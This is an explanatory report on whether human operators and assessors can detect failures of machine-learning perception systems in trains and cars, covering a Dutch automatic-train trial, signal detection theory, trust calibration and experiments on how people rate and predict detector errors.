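# Can Human Operators Judge When AI Perception Fails? Oversight in Safety-Critical Transport

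## What do operators and assessors have to judge?

A perception system is the sensors and software a vehicle uses to detect the people, vehicles, signals and obstacles around it. In cars and trains, and to a lesser extent in ships and aircraft, these systems now rely on machine learning, which means engineers train the software on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The software makes mistakes, and manufacturers and regulators often name a person as the safeguard. That person may be a driver who keeps watching the road, an employee in a control room, or an engineer who decides whether the system is fit for service. Whether people can do the job depends on what they have to judge, which depends first on how the system detects things.

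### From sensor data to a detection

A camera records shape and colour but does not measure distance directly. Radar and lidar do, by timing the echo of radio waves or laser pulses. Manufacturers usually combine several kinds of sensor, because each has weaknesses that another can cover. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) divides an autonomous system's operation into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act.

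A Dutch railway trial shows the steps in detail. Between June and September 2025, the national operator NS ran a converted passenger train under automatic control between Hengelo and Enschede, without passengers and with a safety driver on board. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes its perception system. Two cameras side by side each take an image, and the software calculates distance from how far each point shifts between the two. A neural network trained on 8,835 images then draws a box around anything it classifies as a person, a train, a buffer stop or a road vehicle. A tracker links the boxes from one image to the next, which gives each object an identity and smooths over momentary errors. The software then estimates how far along the train's path each object lies and how far to the side. The train stops for an object on the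 track or within half a metre of it, and slows down for one within a metre and a half. The perception steps take at most a tenth of a second for each new image.

The network on this train has no label for a cow or a fallen tree. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that a model cannot give a correct answer for an object outside its categories. Their example is a dog crossing the road in front of a model that never learned the category "dog". The decision-making software cannot correct the omission because, as Molloy and McDermid explain, it has no other source against which to check the picture it receives. A vehicle with a sound decision rule will therefore still drive into a pedestrian whom the picture leaves out.

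### What the errors look like

A miss is a failure to detect something that is present. Molloy and McDermid reproduce a street scene in which a detector found several pedestrians at a crossing but missed one partly hidden behind another person and two partly hidden by trees. They consider the result arguably safe because the detector found the pedestrian most exposed to the car. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles during the runs in the Dutch trial, but most of the obstacles were buffer stops and other trains, approached at about 20 km/h in good weather. On a separate set of 600 test images, the same network missed mainly distant objects, people in crowds and groups of parked vehicles.

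A false alarm is a detection when the thing reported is absent. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which a cloud formation appears as a crossing truck, and another on which the moon appears as an amber traffic light. The Dutch train produced a milder kind of false alarm when it reacted to people standing safely behind the platform line and, in curves, to trains on the neighbouring track. Those people and trains were real, but the system wrongly treated them as obstacles, so the number of false alarms depends on whether one takes the system to be reporting objects or obstacles.

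Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that a miss on a railway may lead to a collision, which is usually fatal when it involves a person, while a false alarm may only cause a delay. A false alarm is more dangerous on a road, because a car that brakes unnecessarily can be hit from behind.

Detections can also come too late. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Molloy and McDermid. The cameras that guided the Dutch train detected a person reliably up to about 50 metres away, in tests with a mannequin in a reflective vest. Braakman and colleagues calculate that the train needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h and 247 metres from 80 km/h, the highest speed of the trial. At that speed, the train could not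 stop in time for a person first detected 50 metres ahead.

The Tempe crash is also an example of a lost track. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes rather than across the road. The Dutch engineers guarded against a related error by having their train keep its stop command for a while after an obstacle vanishes from the detections, in case the obstacle is still there.

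Some failures cause an obvious reaction. When the perception computer on the Dutch train developed a fault, the train braked fully and remained stopped. If the network overlooks a person, there is no such reaction, because the software detects no fault. This is a silent failure, one that the system does not report to the operator. The network's confidence scores do not reliably reveal such failures because, as Ferreira and colleagues write, a model can be wrong with high confidence. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, separate software that checks during operation whether the output can be trusted. If the monitors also miss the failure, somebody has to compare what the vehicle is doing with its actual surroundings.

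### Who judges, and when

That comparison shows whether the system is failing now, in one scene, and there are often only seconds to make it. Judging how good the system is overall means estimating how often it fails over many scenes, which requires some record or memory of them.

An on-board operator, whether a driver, pilot, watchkeeper or test driver, has to both spot the failure in front of the vehicle and decide, hour by hour, how closely the system needs watching. In the first phase of the Dutch trial, the safety driver repeatedly stepped in as the train approached obstacles, until the engineers had sorted out how the subsystems worked together.

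A remote assistant responds to a driverless vehicle's requests for help or advises it from another location, but does not steer it. The role is new, and the main standard for road automation added terms for remote support only in its 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Staff in the Dutch control centre in Utrecht had a larger role, since they could brake the train and then drive it from their desks. In both cases, the remote person depends on what the vehicle transmits, including its camera images.

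Assessors judge performance for testing, audit or approval, not during a journey. Experts are still discussing how to audit railway AI, but in Müller's view auditing ultimately depends on people evaluating the system. An assessor can replay a scene and may have ground truth, an independent record of what was present. The difficulty is separating the task of a perception component from the task of a driver. A component that detects people does only that, whereas train drivers judge the risk of collision from a person's position, movement, appearance and apparent state of mind. The assessor therefore has to count a missed person as a miss even if that person was at a safe distance, but should not mark the component down for failing to judge that risk, which is not its task.

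How much the operator has to monitor depends on the level of automation. Roads and railways have separate scales, and six of their levels matter here. The road levels follow SAE International (2021), the engineering standards body. The railway's Grades of Automation (GoA) follow Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body.

| Level | What the automation does | Who watches the way ahead |
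|---|---|---|
| Road, Level 2 (partial automation) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver, constantly |
| Road, Level 3 | Drives under limited conditions | The perception system; the driver must take over on request |
| Road, Level 4 | Drives under limited conditions | The perception system; no takeover required |
| Rail, GoA2 | Drives and stops the train | The driver in the cab |
| Rail, GoA3 | Runs the train, including departure | The perception system; an attendant can take control in an emergency |
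| Rail, GoA4 | Runs the train with no qualified staff on board | The perception system |

A Level 2 driver has to notice failures that the system doesn't report. A Level 3 driver only has to respond when the system requests it, and a system that has overlooked a pedestrian won't make a request. On railways, the same change comes after GoA2, but train drivers do more than look for obstacles. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, asks in its *Goal-setting Principles* that whatever replaces the driver of an unattended train perform at least as well as the driver, which may include noticing track defects or severe weather and responding to how people behave.

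SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the roles that the design assigns to the human and the automation. Calling a car Level 2 therefore means that the driver is supposed to be watching, but it doesn't establish whether a driver can watch well enough.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of correct decisions is a bad measure of how well someone detects failures. Suppose a perception system fails in 10 situations out of 10,000. An operator who never intervenes makes the right decision in 9,990 of them, or 99.9%, but detects none of the failures.

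Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, avoids this problem. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied it to people who work alongside automated alerts, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who oversee AI. In this theory, an operator always has some evidence that something may be wrong, such as a car that has not begun to slow for a pedestrian. The evidence tends to be stronger when the system is failing, but it is noisy, so a normal situation sometimes looks alarming and a failure sometimes looks normal. If we plot how often each strength of evidence occurs, normal situations and failures form two overlapping bell curves.

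Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of those curves in standard deviations: how well the operator can tell failures from normal operation. The criterion, c, is the strength of evidence at which the operator acts, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas, where H is the share of failures caught and F the share of normal cases in which the operator intervenes needlessly:

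d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Take an operator who catches 80% of failures and intervenes needlessly in 10% of normal cases. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is 0.22, a little on the reluctant side. (F counts the operator's false alarms. When the perception system raises a false alarm of its own, that is a failure for the operator to catch.)

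Now let the same operator become more or less willing to step in, with eyesight, attention and view of the road unchanged. The sensitivity stays at 2.1, and both rates move together:

| Criterion c | Failures caught | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (very reluctant) | 52% | 2% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 10% |
| −0.58 | 95% | 32% |
| −1.26 (very ready) | 99% | 58% |

An operator in the last row looks far more vigilant than one in the first but is no better at telling a failure from normal driving. Wixted says that instructions and incentives can shift a criterion, so telling staff to intervene whenever in doubt can raise the number of failures caught without improving their judgement. Catching 99% of failures while intervening needlessly in only 10% of normal cases would require a d′ of about 3.6.

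The trade-off is worse when failures are rare. In the 10,000 situations above, the operator with the 80% and 10% rates catches 8 of the 10 failures and intervenes needlessly 999 times. The very reluctant operator intervenes needlessly about 200 times but catches only 5 of the failures.

Wixted stresses that a test based on signal detection theory must include cases both with and without a failure. If an experiment shows people only failures, it cannot distinguish someone who detects failures well from someone who reports one every time. The theory's formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which real data often contradict. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) observe in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory also classifies every event as either signal or noise, with nothing in between. Perception errors do not always fit these two categories. A detection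 at 50 metres is in time for the Dutch train at 34 km/h but too late at 40 km/h, when the train needs 68 metres to stop, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a failure before scoring anyone's answers.

### Knowing how often it fails

A person can have a high d′ and still be badly wrong about how reliable the system is. If a detector misses 2 people in every 100 and an operator puts the figure at 10, the estimate is off by eight percentage points, however good the operator is at spotting each miss. Someone else may know the 2% figure from a test report and still overlook the next miss. The way to check a reliability estimate is to compare it with the true rate, without counting the operator's hits and needless interventions.

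Estimates matter because they affect trust, and trust affects how much people rely on a machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and calls it calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and one likely result is complacency, which means checking the system less than its risk of failure warrants. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to switch off or ignore equipment that would have helped.

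Trust that is correct on average can still be wrong in a particular situation. Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows differences in capability (resolution), whether it distinguishes one function from another (functional specificity), and whether it changes with the moment and the situation (temporal specificity). In this report, calibrated trust means trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. On the Dutch train, a supervisor with calibrated trust would rely on the detection of people in a shunting yard at 20 km/h, where the train can stop within 20 metres, but would give it little weight on the open line at 80 km/h. At night the same supervisor would have almost no evidence to judge by, because every run took place in daylight. Trust can also become miscalibrated when the system changes. Molloy and McDermid point out that manufacturers change core software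 by remote update, so a car may behave differently in the morning than it did the night before.

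## How do people rate a detector when they can see its mistakes?

People may misjudge a perception system because they overlook its mistakes, or because they see them but weigh them badly. Müller studied only the second problem, by showing people every mistake. In three experiments, laypeople rated a person detector for automatic trains. They saw the original image and the detector's result side by side and had no time limit.

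### The experiments

Müller recruited 33 new participants for each experiment through Dresden University of Technology. They were 18 to 74 years old, and about 28 on average. They learned from a short video that the AI's only task was to detect people, and that it should find everyone and not mistake objects for people. They also learned that the AI could not assess risks, such as whether somebody might step onto the tracks.

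Participants then rated 48 sequences of ten still images. Each image showed 1 to 15 people near railway tracks, either at ordinary stations or in a shunting yard where people crossed the tracks, lay on them or stood about in groups. A red ellipse covered each person the AI had supposedly detected. Müller's team placed the ellipses by hand instead of using a real AI, so that they could choose whom the "AI" missed and in which images. The sequences came in sets of three with a common theme, such as three different people lying on the tracks in front of an approaching train. The type of mistake rotated among the three from one participant to the next, which kept the scenes similar for every type of mistake.

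For each sequence, participants watched the ten original images, then rated each one by answering "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 (very poorly) to 100 (very well). They then watched a replay, rated the sequence as a whole and wrote down their reasons. A session took between 45 minutes and two and a half hours. The ratings below are averages for whole sequences, except where they concern single images.

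A rating on this scale has no true value to compare it with, unlike an estimate of how often a detector fails. Nobody can show that a detector that misses a person in three images deserves 80 points rather than 65. The experiments can therefore only test whether ratings rise and fall with the things they ought to depend on.

### Misses and false alarms

In the first experiment, a third of the sequences contained no mistakes. In another third, the AI missed people who were hard to see because they were small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. In the rest, it missed people in plain view. The second experiment replaced these obvious misses with false alarms, in which an ellipse covered an object such as a safety vest, a poster or a piece of railway equipment. The third experiment combined misses of hard-to-see people with false alarms in the same sequences.

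| What the simulated AI did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected everyone, with no false alarms | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Missed people in plain view | 53.9 | – | – |
| Raised a false alarm | – | 78.8 | – |
| Missed people and raised a false alarm | – | – | 65.1 |

(The article's text gives 53.0 for obvious misses, but the differences it reports fit the 53.9 in its table. The journal's table for the second experiment mostly repeats the first experiment's ratings by mistake, and the correct ones are in Müller's preprint.)

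Participants were only a little more lenient when the AI missed a person who was hard to see. They rated it about 29 points lower than for perfect detection in those cases, and another 12 points lower when the person was obvious. Müller checked whether the "hard-to-see" people had been too easy to spot. The rating was 56.4 when they were relatively easy to detect, close to the rating for obvious misses. It rose to 69.9 when they were barely visible, but that was still about 25 points below perfect detection.

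The leniency has three possible causes. Participants may assume that an AI sees roughly as they do, and forgive it for missing people they could hardly make out themselves. Small figures also tend to be far away, which may leave the train time to brake. Finally, figures usually looked small at the start of a sequence and larger later, so a hard-to-see miss was often a late detection, whereas an obvious miss often meant that the AI had lost a person it had already found. Participants mentioned such losses and fluctuations in 13.5% of their explanations in the first experiment. The three causes overlap in these images, so the ratings don't show how much each one contributed.

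Participants gave perfect detection about 95 points, however hard the scene was. They gave 95.7 for finding everyone in a crowd of eight or more and 95.0 for finding a single person. They seem to have started from the top of the scale and subtracted points for mistakes, which left no room to reward an outstanding performance. Ratings like these would not distinguish between two detectors that made no errors, even if one had faced much harder scenes.

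Some participants praised the AI in writing for highlighting people who were still too small for them to see. A rater who cannot see the person cannot tell such a detection from a false alarm, so Müller expected that people might become more sceptical in the second experiment, where false alarms could occur. They did not become more sceptical, as the rating for perfect detection was the same as in the first experiment and the rating for hard-to-see misses fell by less than a point.

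False alarms lowered ratings by 16.3 points compared with perfect detection, a little over half the drop for a miss. (The article's text gives the drop as 21.2, but that is measured from 100 rather than from the 95.1 that perfect detection received.) Müller notes that earlier studies often found false alarms more damaging than misses to people's trust and performance. Most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, while in this one every mistake was easy to see and a false alarm on a railway seemed to put nobody in danger.

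When both mistakes occurred together, the false alarm lowered the rating by only another 6.4 points. If the two reductions added up, the combination in the third experiment would have scored about 55, but it scored 65. The exact gap is uncertain because the comparison involves two different groups of participants, but it suggests that a second type of mistake may lower a detector's rating less once raters have marked it down for the first.

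### How often, and how many people

Ratings barely changed with how long a miss lasted. The next table shows ratings for hard-to-see misses by the number of images affected. The second column gives the detection rate for one missed person.

| Images with a miss, out of 10 | Person detected in | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% of images | 73.4 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
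| 3 | 70% | 65.6 | 61.7 | 68.4 |
| 4–9 | 10–60% | 63.6 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| 10 | 0% | 61.3 | 62.1 | 66.6 |

In the first experiment, an AI that missed a person in three of ten images scored 65.6, and one that missed the person in all ten scored 61.3. Compared with perfect detection, the first three missed images lowered the rating by nearly ten points each, and the other seven lowered it by about 0.6 points each. In the second experiment, the AI that never detected the person scored slightly higher than the one that missed the person three times. For obvious misses, the gap in that direction was larger, 54.3 for ten images against 45.3 for three, but it was not statistically significant. The only reliable difference in any of the experiments was between two affected images and more than two.

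Psychologists have found that people's judgements of how bad a remembered pain was depend very little on how long it lasted. This pattern, called duration neglect, may explain these ratings, but the sequences differed in other ways too. A person the AI missed in all ten images may have been tiny or half hidden throughout. When the AI missed a person in only three images, raters could see that it was able to detect that person and then failed to, which they could reasonably find more worrying. To separate these explanations, a study would need to show the same person in the same scene and change only the number of missed images.

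Ratings of single images suggest the same tendency. Müller averaged each participant's ten image ratings and found that these averages were higher than the same participants' ratings of the whole sequence, by 8.3 points for hard-to-see misses and 15.1 for obvious ones. There was no such difference with perfect detection. For example, if a rater gives 95 to each of seven faultless images and 45 to each of three with a miss, the average is 80. If the same rater gives the whole sequence 65, they are giving the three images with misses more weight than the average does.

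That may be too harsh, since a train does not decide to brake based on one image, and a tracker like the one on the Dutch train can bridge a momentary gap. The procedure may also partly explain it, because everyone rated the images first and so had already seen the mistakes once before rating the sequence. Either way, an AI's score in an audit depends partly on whether the assessor rates images or sequences. Each further image that a rater marks down must lower the average of the image ratings, but it need not lower the rating of the sequence.

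The effect of the number of people in the scene was easier to understand, at least for groups of up to seven. In the first experiment, a hard-to-see miss scored 57.4 when the missed person was the only one there, 72.6 when there were two to four people and 75.9 when there were five to seven. A rating based on the detection rate should rise in this way, because a detector that misses the only person detects nobody, while one that misses one person in six still detects 83%. With eight or more people, however, the score dropped to 58.7, and the same drop appeared in both later experiments. Müller's explanation is that the sequences with large groups tended to show people in danger, for instance crossing the tracks.

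### The effect of danger

No other factor in the experiments changed the ratings as much as where the missed person was. Müller sorted the misses by distance from the train and by whether the person was inside the train's profile, the space in which a passing train would hit them. These are the ratings for hard-to-see misses in the first experiment:

| Position of the missed person | Under 40 m away | 40–80 m | Over 80 m |
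|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the train's profile | 36.3 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| Outside it | 68.6 | 76.5 | 81.9 |

People rated the same kind of mistake 36 when it involved a person on the tracks right in front of the train and 82 when it involved someone far off to the side. In the later experiments, the corresponding ratings were 38 and 80, and 45 and 85. For obvious misses, ratings were about 45 when the person was inside the profile and about 65 when the person was outside it, but distance made no significant difference.

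Visibility could explain part of the effect, because people close to the camera look bigger and missing them is harder to excuse. It does not easily explain the difference between the two rows of the table, though. Within 40 metres of the train, raters scored a miss inside the profile 32 points lower than a miss outside it. People on the tracks may also have differed in posture from people beside the tracks, but a gap of that size suggests that raters were thinking about what the train would hit.

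Participants' written reasons support this. In the first experiment, apart from the AI's hits and misses, they most often mentioned the person's distance from the train (15% of explanations) and whether the person was on the tracks (14%). A few participants marked the AI down for highlighting people who were obviously safe, although its task was to highlight everyone. In a later study on explanations of AI decisions, *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) again found that a person's distance from the tracks influenced ratings more than the other features they varied.

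Position mattered a great deal even after people were told in the video that the AI could not assess danger. According to Müller, this is because people take in a person's presence and whether that person is at risk at the same time, and find it hard to judge one without the other.

The wording of the instructions offers a simpler explanation. The same video introduced the study as research into how people evaluate the safety of AI systems, and the on-screen question was how well the AI had done its "job". The statement about danger described what the AI could do, so a participant could accept it and still think that missing a person in front of a train is a worse failure than missing one in the distance. Müller writes that position shaped the ratings "despite better knowledge", but people who know that the AI cannot assess danger need not ignore danger when they rate it. Repeating the experiment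 with instructions to count every missed person equally would show whether participants can leave danger out when they try.

### A different question, or the right one?

Müller concludes that participants may have answered a broader question than the one they were asked, rating how well the AI avoided collisions instead of how well it detected people. This would be an example of what psychologists call attribute substitution, in which people facing a difficult judgement answer an easier, related question, often without noticing. Participants could see at a glance how dangerous a scene was, but they had to count to work out a detection rate.

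But the participants arguably asked the better question, because engineers have been trying to build the same concern into their own measurements. The usual scores for object detectors count all errors alike. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers such a score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. When they weighted errors by the braking or steering needed to avoid a collision, 65% to 93% of the errors in two large driving datasets fell below their thresholds for a critical error. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise defines an object's criticality by how necessary it is to perceive that object to avoid a dangerous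 situation.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further than Müller's participants did. In its worked example, a detector finds five of the nine objects in a street scene and makes no false detections. Its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) is 100%, and its recall (the share of objects it finds) is about 56%. One of the objects it misses is a cyclist in a critical position, which is enough to reduce its safety score to zero.

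Müller's participants seem to have rated both detection and safety. Missing someone far away and outside the profile lowered the rating by 13 points compared with perfect detection, even though the miss was harmless, so they were not rating safety alone. Missing someone directly in front of the train lowered it by 59 points. If participants had rated only detection, the person's position should have mattered only through its effect on visibility. The comparison between misses and false alarms also fits a mixture of the two. When the affected person or object was outside the profile but within 40 metres, a miss scored 68.5 and a false alarm 77.8. Farther away, where neither mistake threatened anybody, the two scored almost the same.

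The safety part of the mixture was crude. Whether a missed person at 80 metres is in danger depends on the train's speed. Kaul and colleagues calculate the braking a vehicle needs in order to avoid an object it has missed. For an object that stands still, and leaving out the delay before the brakes act, their equations reduce to

a = v² / 2R

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and a the deceleration needed to stop just short of it. A train at 20 km/h needs less than 0.2 m/s² to stop within 80 metres. At 130 km/h it needs more than 8 m/s². Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, assumes an emergency deceleration of 1 m/s² for a train at that speed, which gives a stopping distance of 652 metres. With those brakes, 80 metres is enough only below about 46 km/h.

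Participants gave the AI 62 points when it missed a person on the tracks more than 80 metres away and 36 when the person was within 40 metres. That distinction is sensible in a shunting yard, where most of the sequences were set, but would be falsely reassuring on a main line. A train that began to brake from 130 km/h at 80 metres would still be doing about 122 km/h when it reached the person, compared with about 126 km/h if it began at 40 metres. Participants needed an idea of the train's speed to judge danger properly, but they had little to go on, since the train stood still in three quarters of the sequences and the time between images varied. There is no sign in the ratings that they allowed for speed.

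Their indifference to how long a miss lasted is harder to reconcile with a concern for safety. A system that detects a person after three images can still brake or sound the horn, while one that never detects the person does nothing. Tagiew argues that when a person is on the track, both responses are worth making, however late. Even when a train cannot stop in time for a car stranded on the line, earlier braking reduces the harm, and the horn may give the driver a chance to get out. Someone who rated the AI purely on its ability to prevent harm should therefore have rated it much higher when it missed three images than when it missed ten, unless the people in the ten-image sequences were in much less danger.

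A rating that mixes detection performance with danger has no clear meaning for an assessor. A rating of 60 could describe a detector that missed several people at a safe distance or one that briefly missed a single person on the tracks. The same detector would also score lower in a yard full of people crossing the tracks than on a quiet platform, even if it detected the same proportion of people in both. Kaul and colleagues avoid this by calculating danger separately, from recorded distances and speeds. They present the results as an addition to the ordinary detection scores, not as a substitute for testing the complete vehicle.

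### Would experts rate differently?

All 99 participants were laypeople. Müller expects experts to give quite different ratings and to differ among themselves. AI specialists might base their ratings more closely on what the detector can do, while railway staff might give danger even more weight than the laypeople did. Müller doubts that training alone would remove the biases, because decades of psychological research have found that instruction often fails to do so.

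Interviews with 33 German train drivers give some idea of what railway experts would look for. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed the drivers 15 pictures taken from the front of a train and asked how dangerous each situation was, why, and what would make it more or less so. The drivers made 11,741 relevant statements. They rarely mentioned how close a person was to the train. They talked about where people stood in relation to the tracks, which way they were moving, what they were doing, and the train's speed and braking ability. They talked more often about what might be going on in people's minds than about their location, such as whether a child in a hood could hear the train or whether a worker in a safety vest knew the rules.

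The laypeople considered much less than the drivers did. Fewer than 4% of their explanations in the first experiment mentioned a person's movement, and fewer than 1% mentioned what the person might do next. The figures are not directly comparable, because the drivers explained how dangerous a scene was and the laypeople explained how well an AI had performed. Some laypeople may have left out intentions and likely movements because they did not expect an AI to understand them.

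The drivers rated a picture of an abandoned pram on the tracks 8.0 out of 10 for danger, almost the highest rating of all. Several reasoned that a mother would soon appear. Some of Müller's lay participants likewise wanted the AI to highlight a pram as a person, because there might be a child inside, and marked it down when it did not. But for a component whose only task is to detect people, highlighting an empty pram is a false alarm. An assessor who shares the drivers' instincts might therefore overlook that mistake, or even deduct points from a detector that correctly ignored the pram.

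## Can people tell what a perception system relies on and where it will fail?

In Müller's rating experiments, the mistakes were already on the screen. An operator would rather know in advance which scenes are likely to cause mistakes, in order to watch those scenes more closely. An assessor also needs to predict mistakes, because no test covers every scene a vehicle will meet. Both would have to understand what the system relies on to recognise a person or a road sign. People tend to assume that it relies on the same things they do, and engineers have developed software intended to show them what it actually uses.

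### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Most experiments on prediction use image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, rather than detectors, which also have to find each object. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, showed 149 people photographs of baseball and of other subjects, mostly other sports. For each photograph, participants said whether it was about baseball and whether a classifier would label it as baseball. They then learned the classifier's answer. The classifier was more than 90% accurate in general, but the researchers picked harder photographs, and it labelled 14 correctly in each of three blocks of 20.

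A control group saw only the photographs. From the second block on, another group also saw four "neighbours" of each photograph, so they could see which pictures the classifier treats as similar. The classifier turns every picture into 4,096 numbers that describe its visual features. The researchers made a map from those numbers, and the neighbours were the pictures closest to the photograph on that map.

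| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Photograph, with neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The control group never did as well as someone who always trusted the classifier would have. With neighbours, participants beat that strategy by 0.3 photographs in the last block. In an earlier experiment by Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, published in 2019, people did not learn to predict a classifier's performance.

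Like an operator's share of correct decisions, these totals don't show how many errors anyone foresaw. If a participant foresees k of the six errors and needlessly expects n errors among the other 14 photographs, the score is k + 14 − n. A score of 12.8 means that n exceeds k by 1.2, so the control group's warnings in the last block were wrong slightly more often than they were right. The participants may still have had some sensitivity. A participant could score 13 by foreseeing three errors and doubting four correct labels, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, or by foreseeing one error and doubting two correct labels, which gives a d′ of only 0.1.

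The neighbours helped most when they matched the label the classifier was about to give, but they also made people worse at identifying what the photographs showed. The control group identified the true subject of about 98% of the photographs throughout. The other group began at 98.9% and fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the pictures a little as the classifier did. That would outweigh the benefit for an on-board operator, who has to know what is really on the road to correct the machine.

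People did much better in Nartker, Zhou and Firestone's *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), which used "natural adversarial examples". These are ordinary, unaltered photographs that a wide range of classifiers get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues had assembled a large set of them in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021). One well-known network of the time was about 2% accurate on this set, roughly 90 percentage points below its usual accuracy. A classifier may label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

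In the first of five experiments, Nartker and colleagues found that untrained people could accurately predict which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, people could also predict what the wrong label would be, so they were not just picking out odd-looking pictures. In the last experiment, which came closest to an operator's situation, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and people could still anticipate the errors.

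The choice of photographs probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. If many classifiers fail on a photograph, the cause is probably something in the photograph, and a person can often see it too. Participants in the baseball study had to predict the errors of one classifier, which may have come from peculiarities of its training. An operator's task is more like theirs, because an operator supervises one system with its own peculiarities.

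### Human eyesight as a model of the machine's

Psychologists use the term cognitive anthropomorphism for the assumption that an AI perceives and reasons as a person does. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* that people tend to assume an AI's decision process mirrors their own, and Bos and colleagues saw the same tendency in their participants. This assumption is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the system. For example, a straw umbrella looks like a broom, and anyone who notices the resemblance can guess that a machine might confuse the two.

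The assumption can even work for images that mean nothing to people at first sight. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, an earlier paper by Zhou and Firestone, used 48 abstract patterns. An algorithm had evolved them to fool AlexNet, an influential early network, into reporting objects such as a pinwheel or a bagel. Two hundred people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from another pattern, and chose the one they thought AlexNet had given. In this and seven other experiments, people could anticipate the machine's answers.

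However, the result depends heavily on the images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested new patterns that looked like television static but that networks confidently assigned to a category. Participants saw three patterns at a time and had to pick the one that belonged to a given category. Their choices agreed with those of AlexNet, and with those of a later network, no more often than chance. Unlike a pattern that keeps some of a pinwheel's shape or colours, static gives a person nothing to recognise.

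Road signs are a more practical case, because someone can alter a sign so that drivers still read it easily but a car's software misreads it. For *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues made three altered versions of each of 22 images of American road signs. One had faint noise, almost invisible to people, calculated to mislead a neural network. Another had a visible pattern with the same purpose. In the third, the researchers scrambled the pixels until neither people nor software could be expected to read the sign. For each of the 88 original and altered images, 166 licensed drivers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that current AI technology would classify it correctly, and also rated whether they recognised the sign themselves.

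Participants' ratings of themselves and the AI averaged 6.16 for the original signs, 6.16 for signs with faint noise, 6.15 for signs with the visible pattern and 2.54 for scrambled signs. They rated the AI slightly lower than themselves overall (5.18 against 5.33), but the gap did not depend significantly on how the sign had been altered. They therefore expected the AI to handle altered signs about as well as they could, although both targeted alterations, the faint noise and the visible pattern, should have made it fail.

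Participants could barely see the noise, so it is understandable that they overlooked it. The result for the visible pattern is more informative, because participants could see the pattern and it made no difference to their ratings. They also thought the AI would be better at recognising signs that matter more for safety, although such software doesn't treat a stop sign as more important than a roundabout sign. However, the ratings measured agreement, so a 6 can't be converted into a probability that the AI would recognise a sign. The researchers also assumed, based on earlier work on these attacks, that the AI would fail, and they didn't specify which AI "current technology" meant. A particular car might recognise some of these signs.

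A machine can rely on something that people ignore even when nobody is attacking it. In shortcut learning, a network picks up a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training images and uses it in place of the feature that matters. Müller and Klausing mention classifiers that fail to recognise cows on a beach, and others that report sheep where there is only green grass. Shen and Huang's *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) shows a picture of a bathroom that a model labelled "shower curtain" although there was no curtain in it. Vision Systems Design's *Researchers develop set of natural images to break image classification systems* (2019) attributes most of the errors on natural adversarial examples to a reliance on colour, texture and background.

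People can easily spot a misleading colour or texture, but they tend to overlook the background and focus on the object in front of it. Shortcuts are also hard to discover from experience because they give the right answer wherever conditions resemble the training images. If all the dangerous scenes in a railway dataset came from one location, the AI might learn to recognise that location instead of judging how far a person is from the track. A supervisor on that stretch would see it repeatedly classify dangerous scenes correctly and have no reason to expect it to fail on another line.

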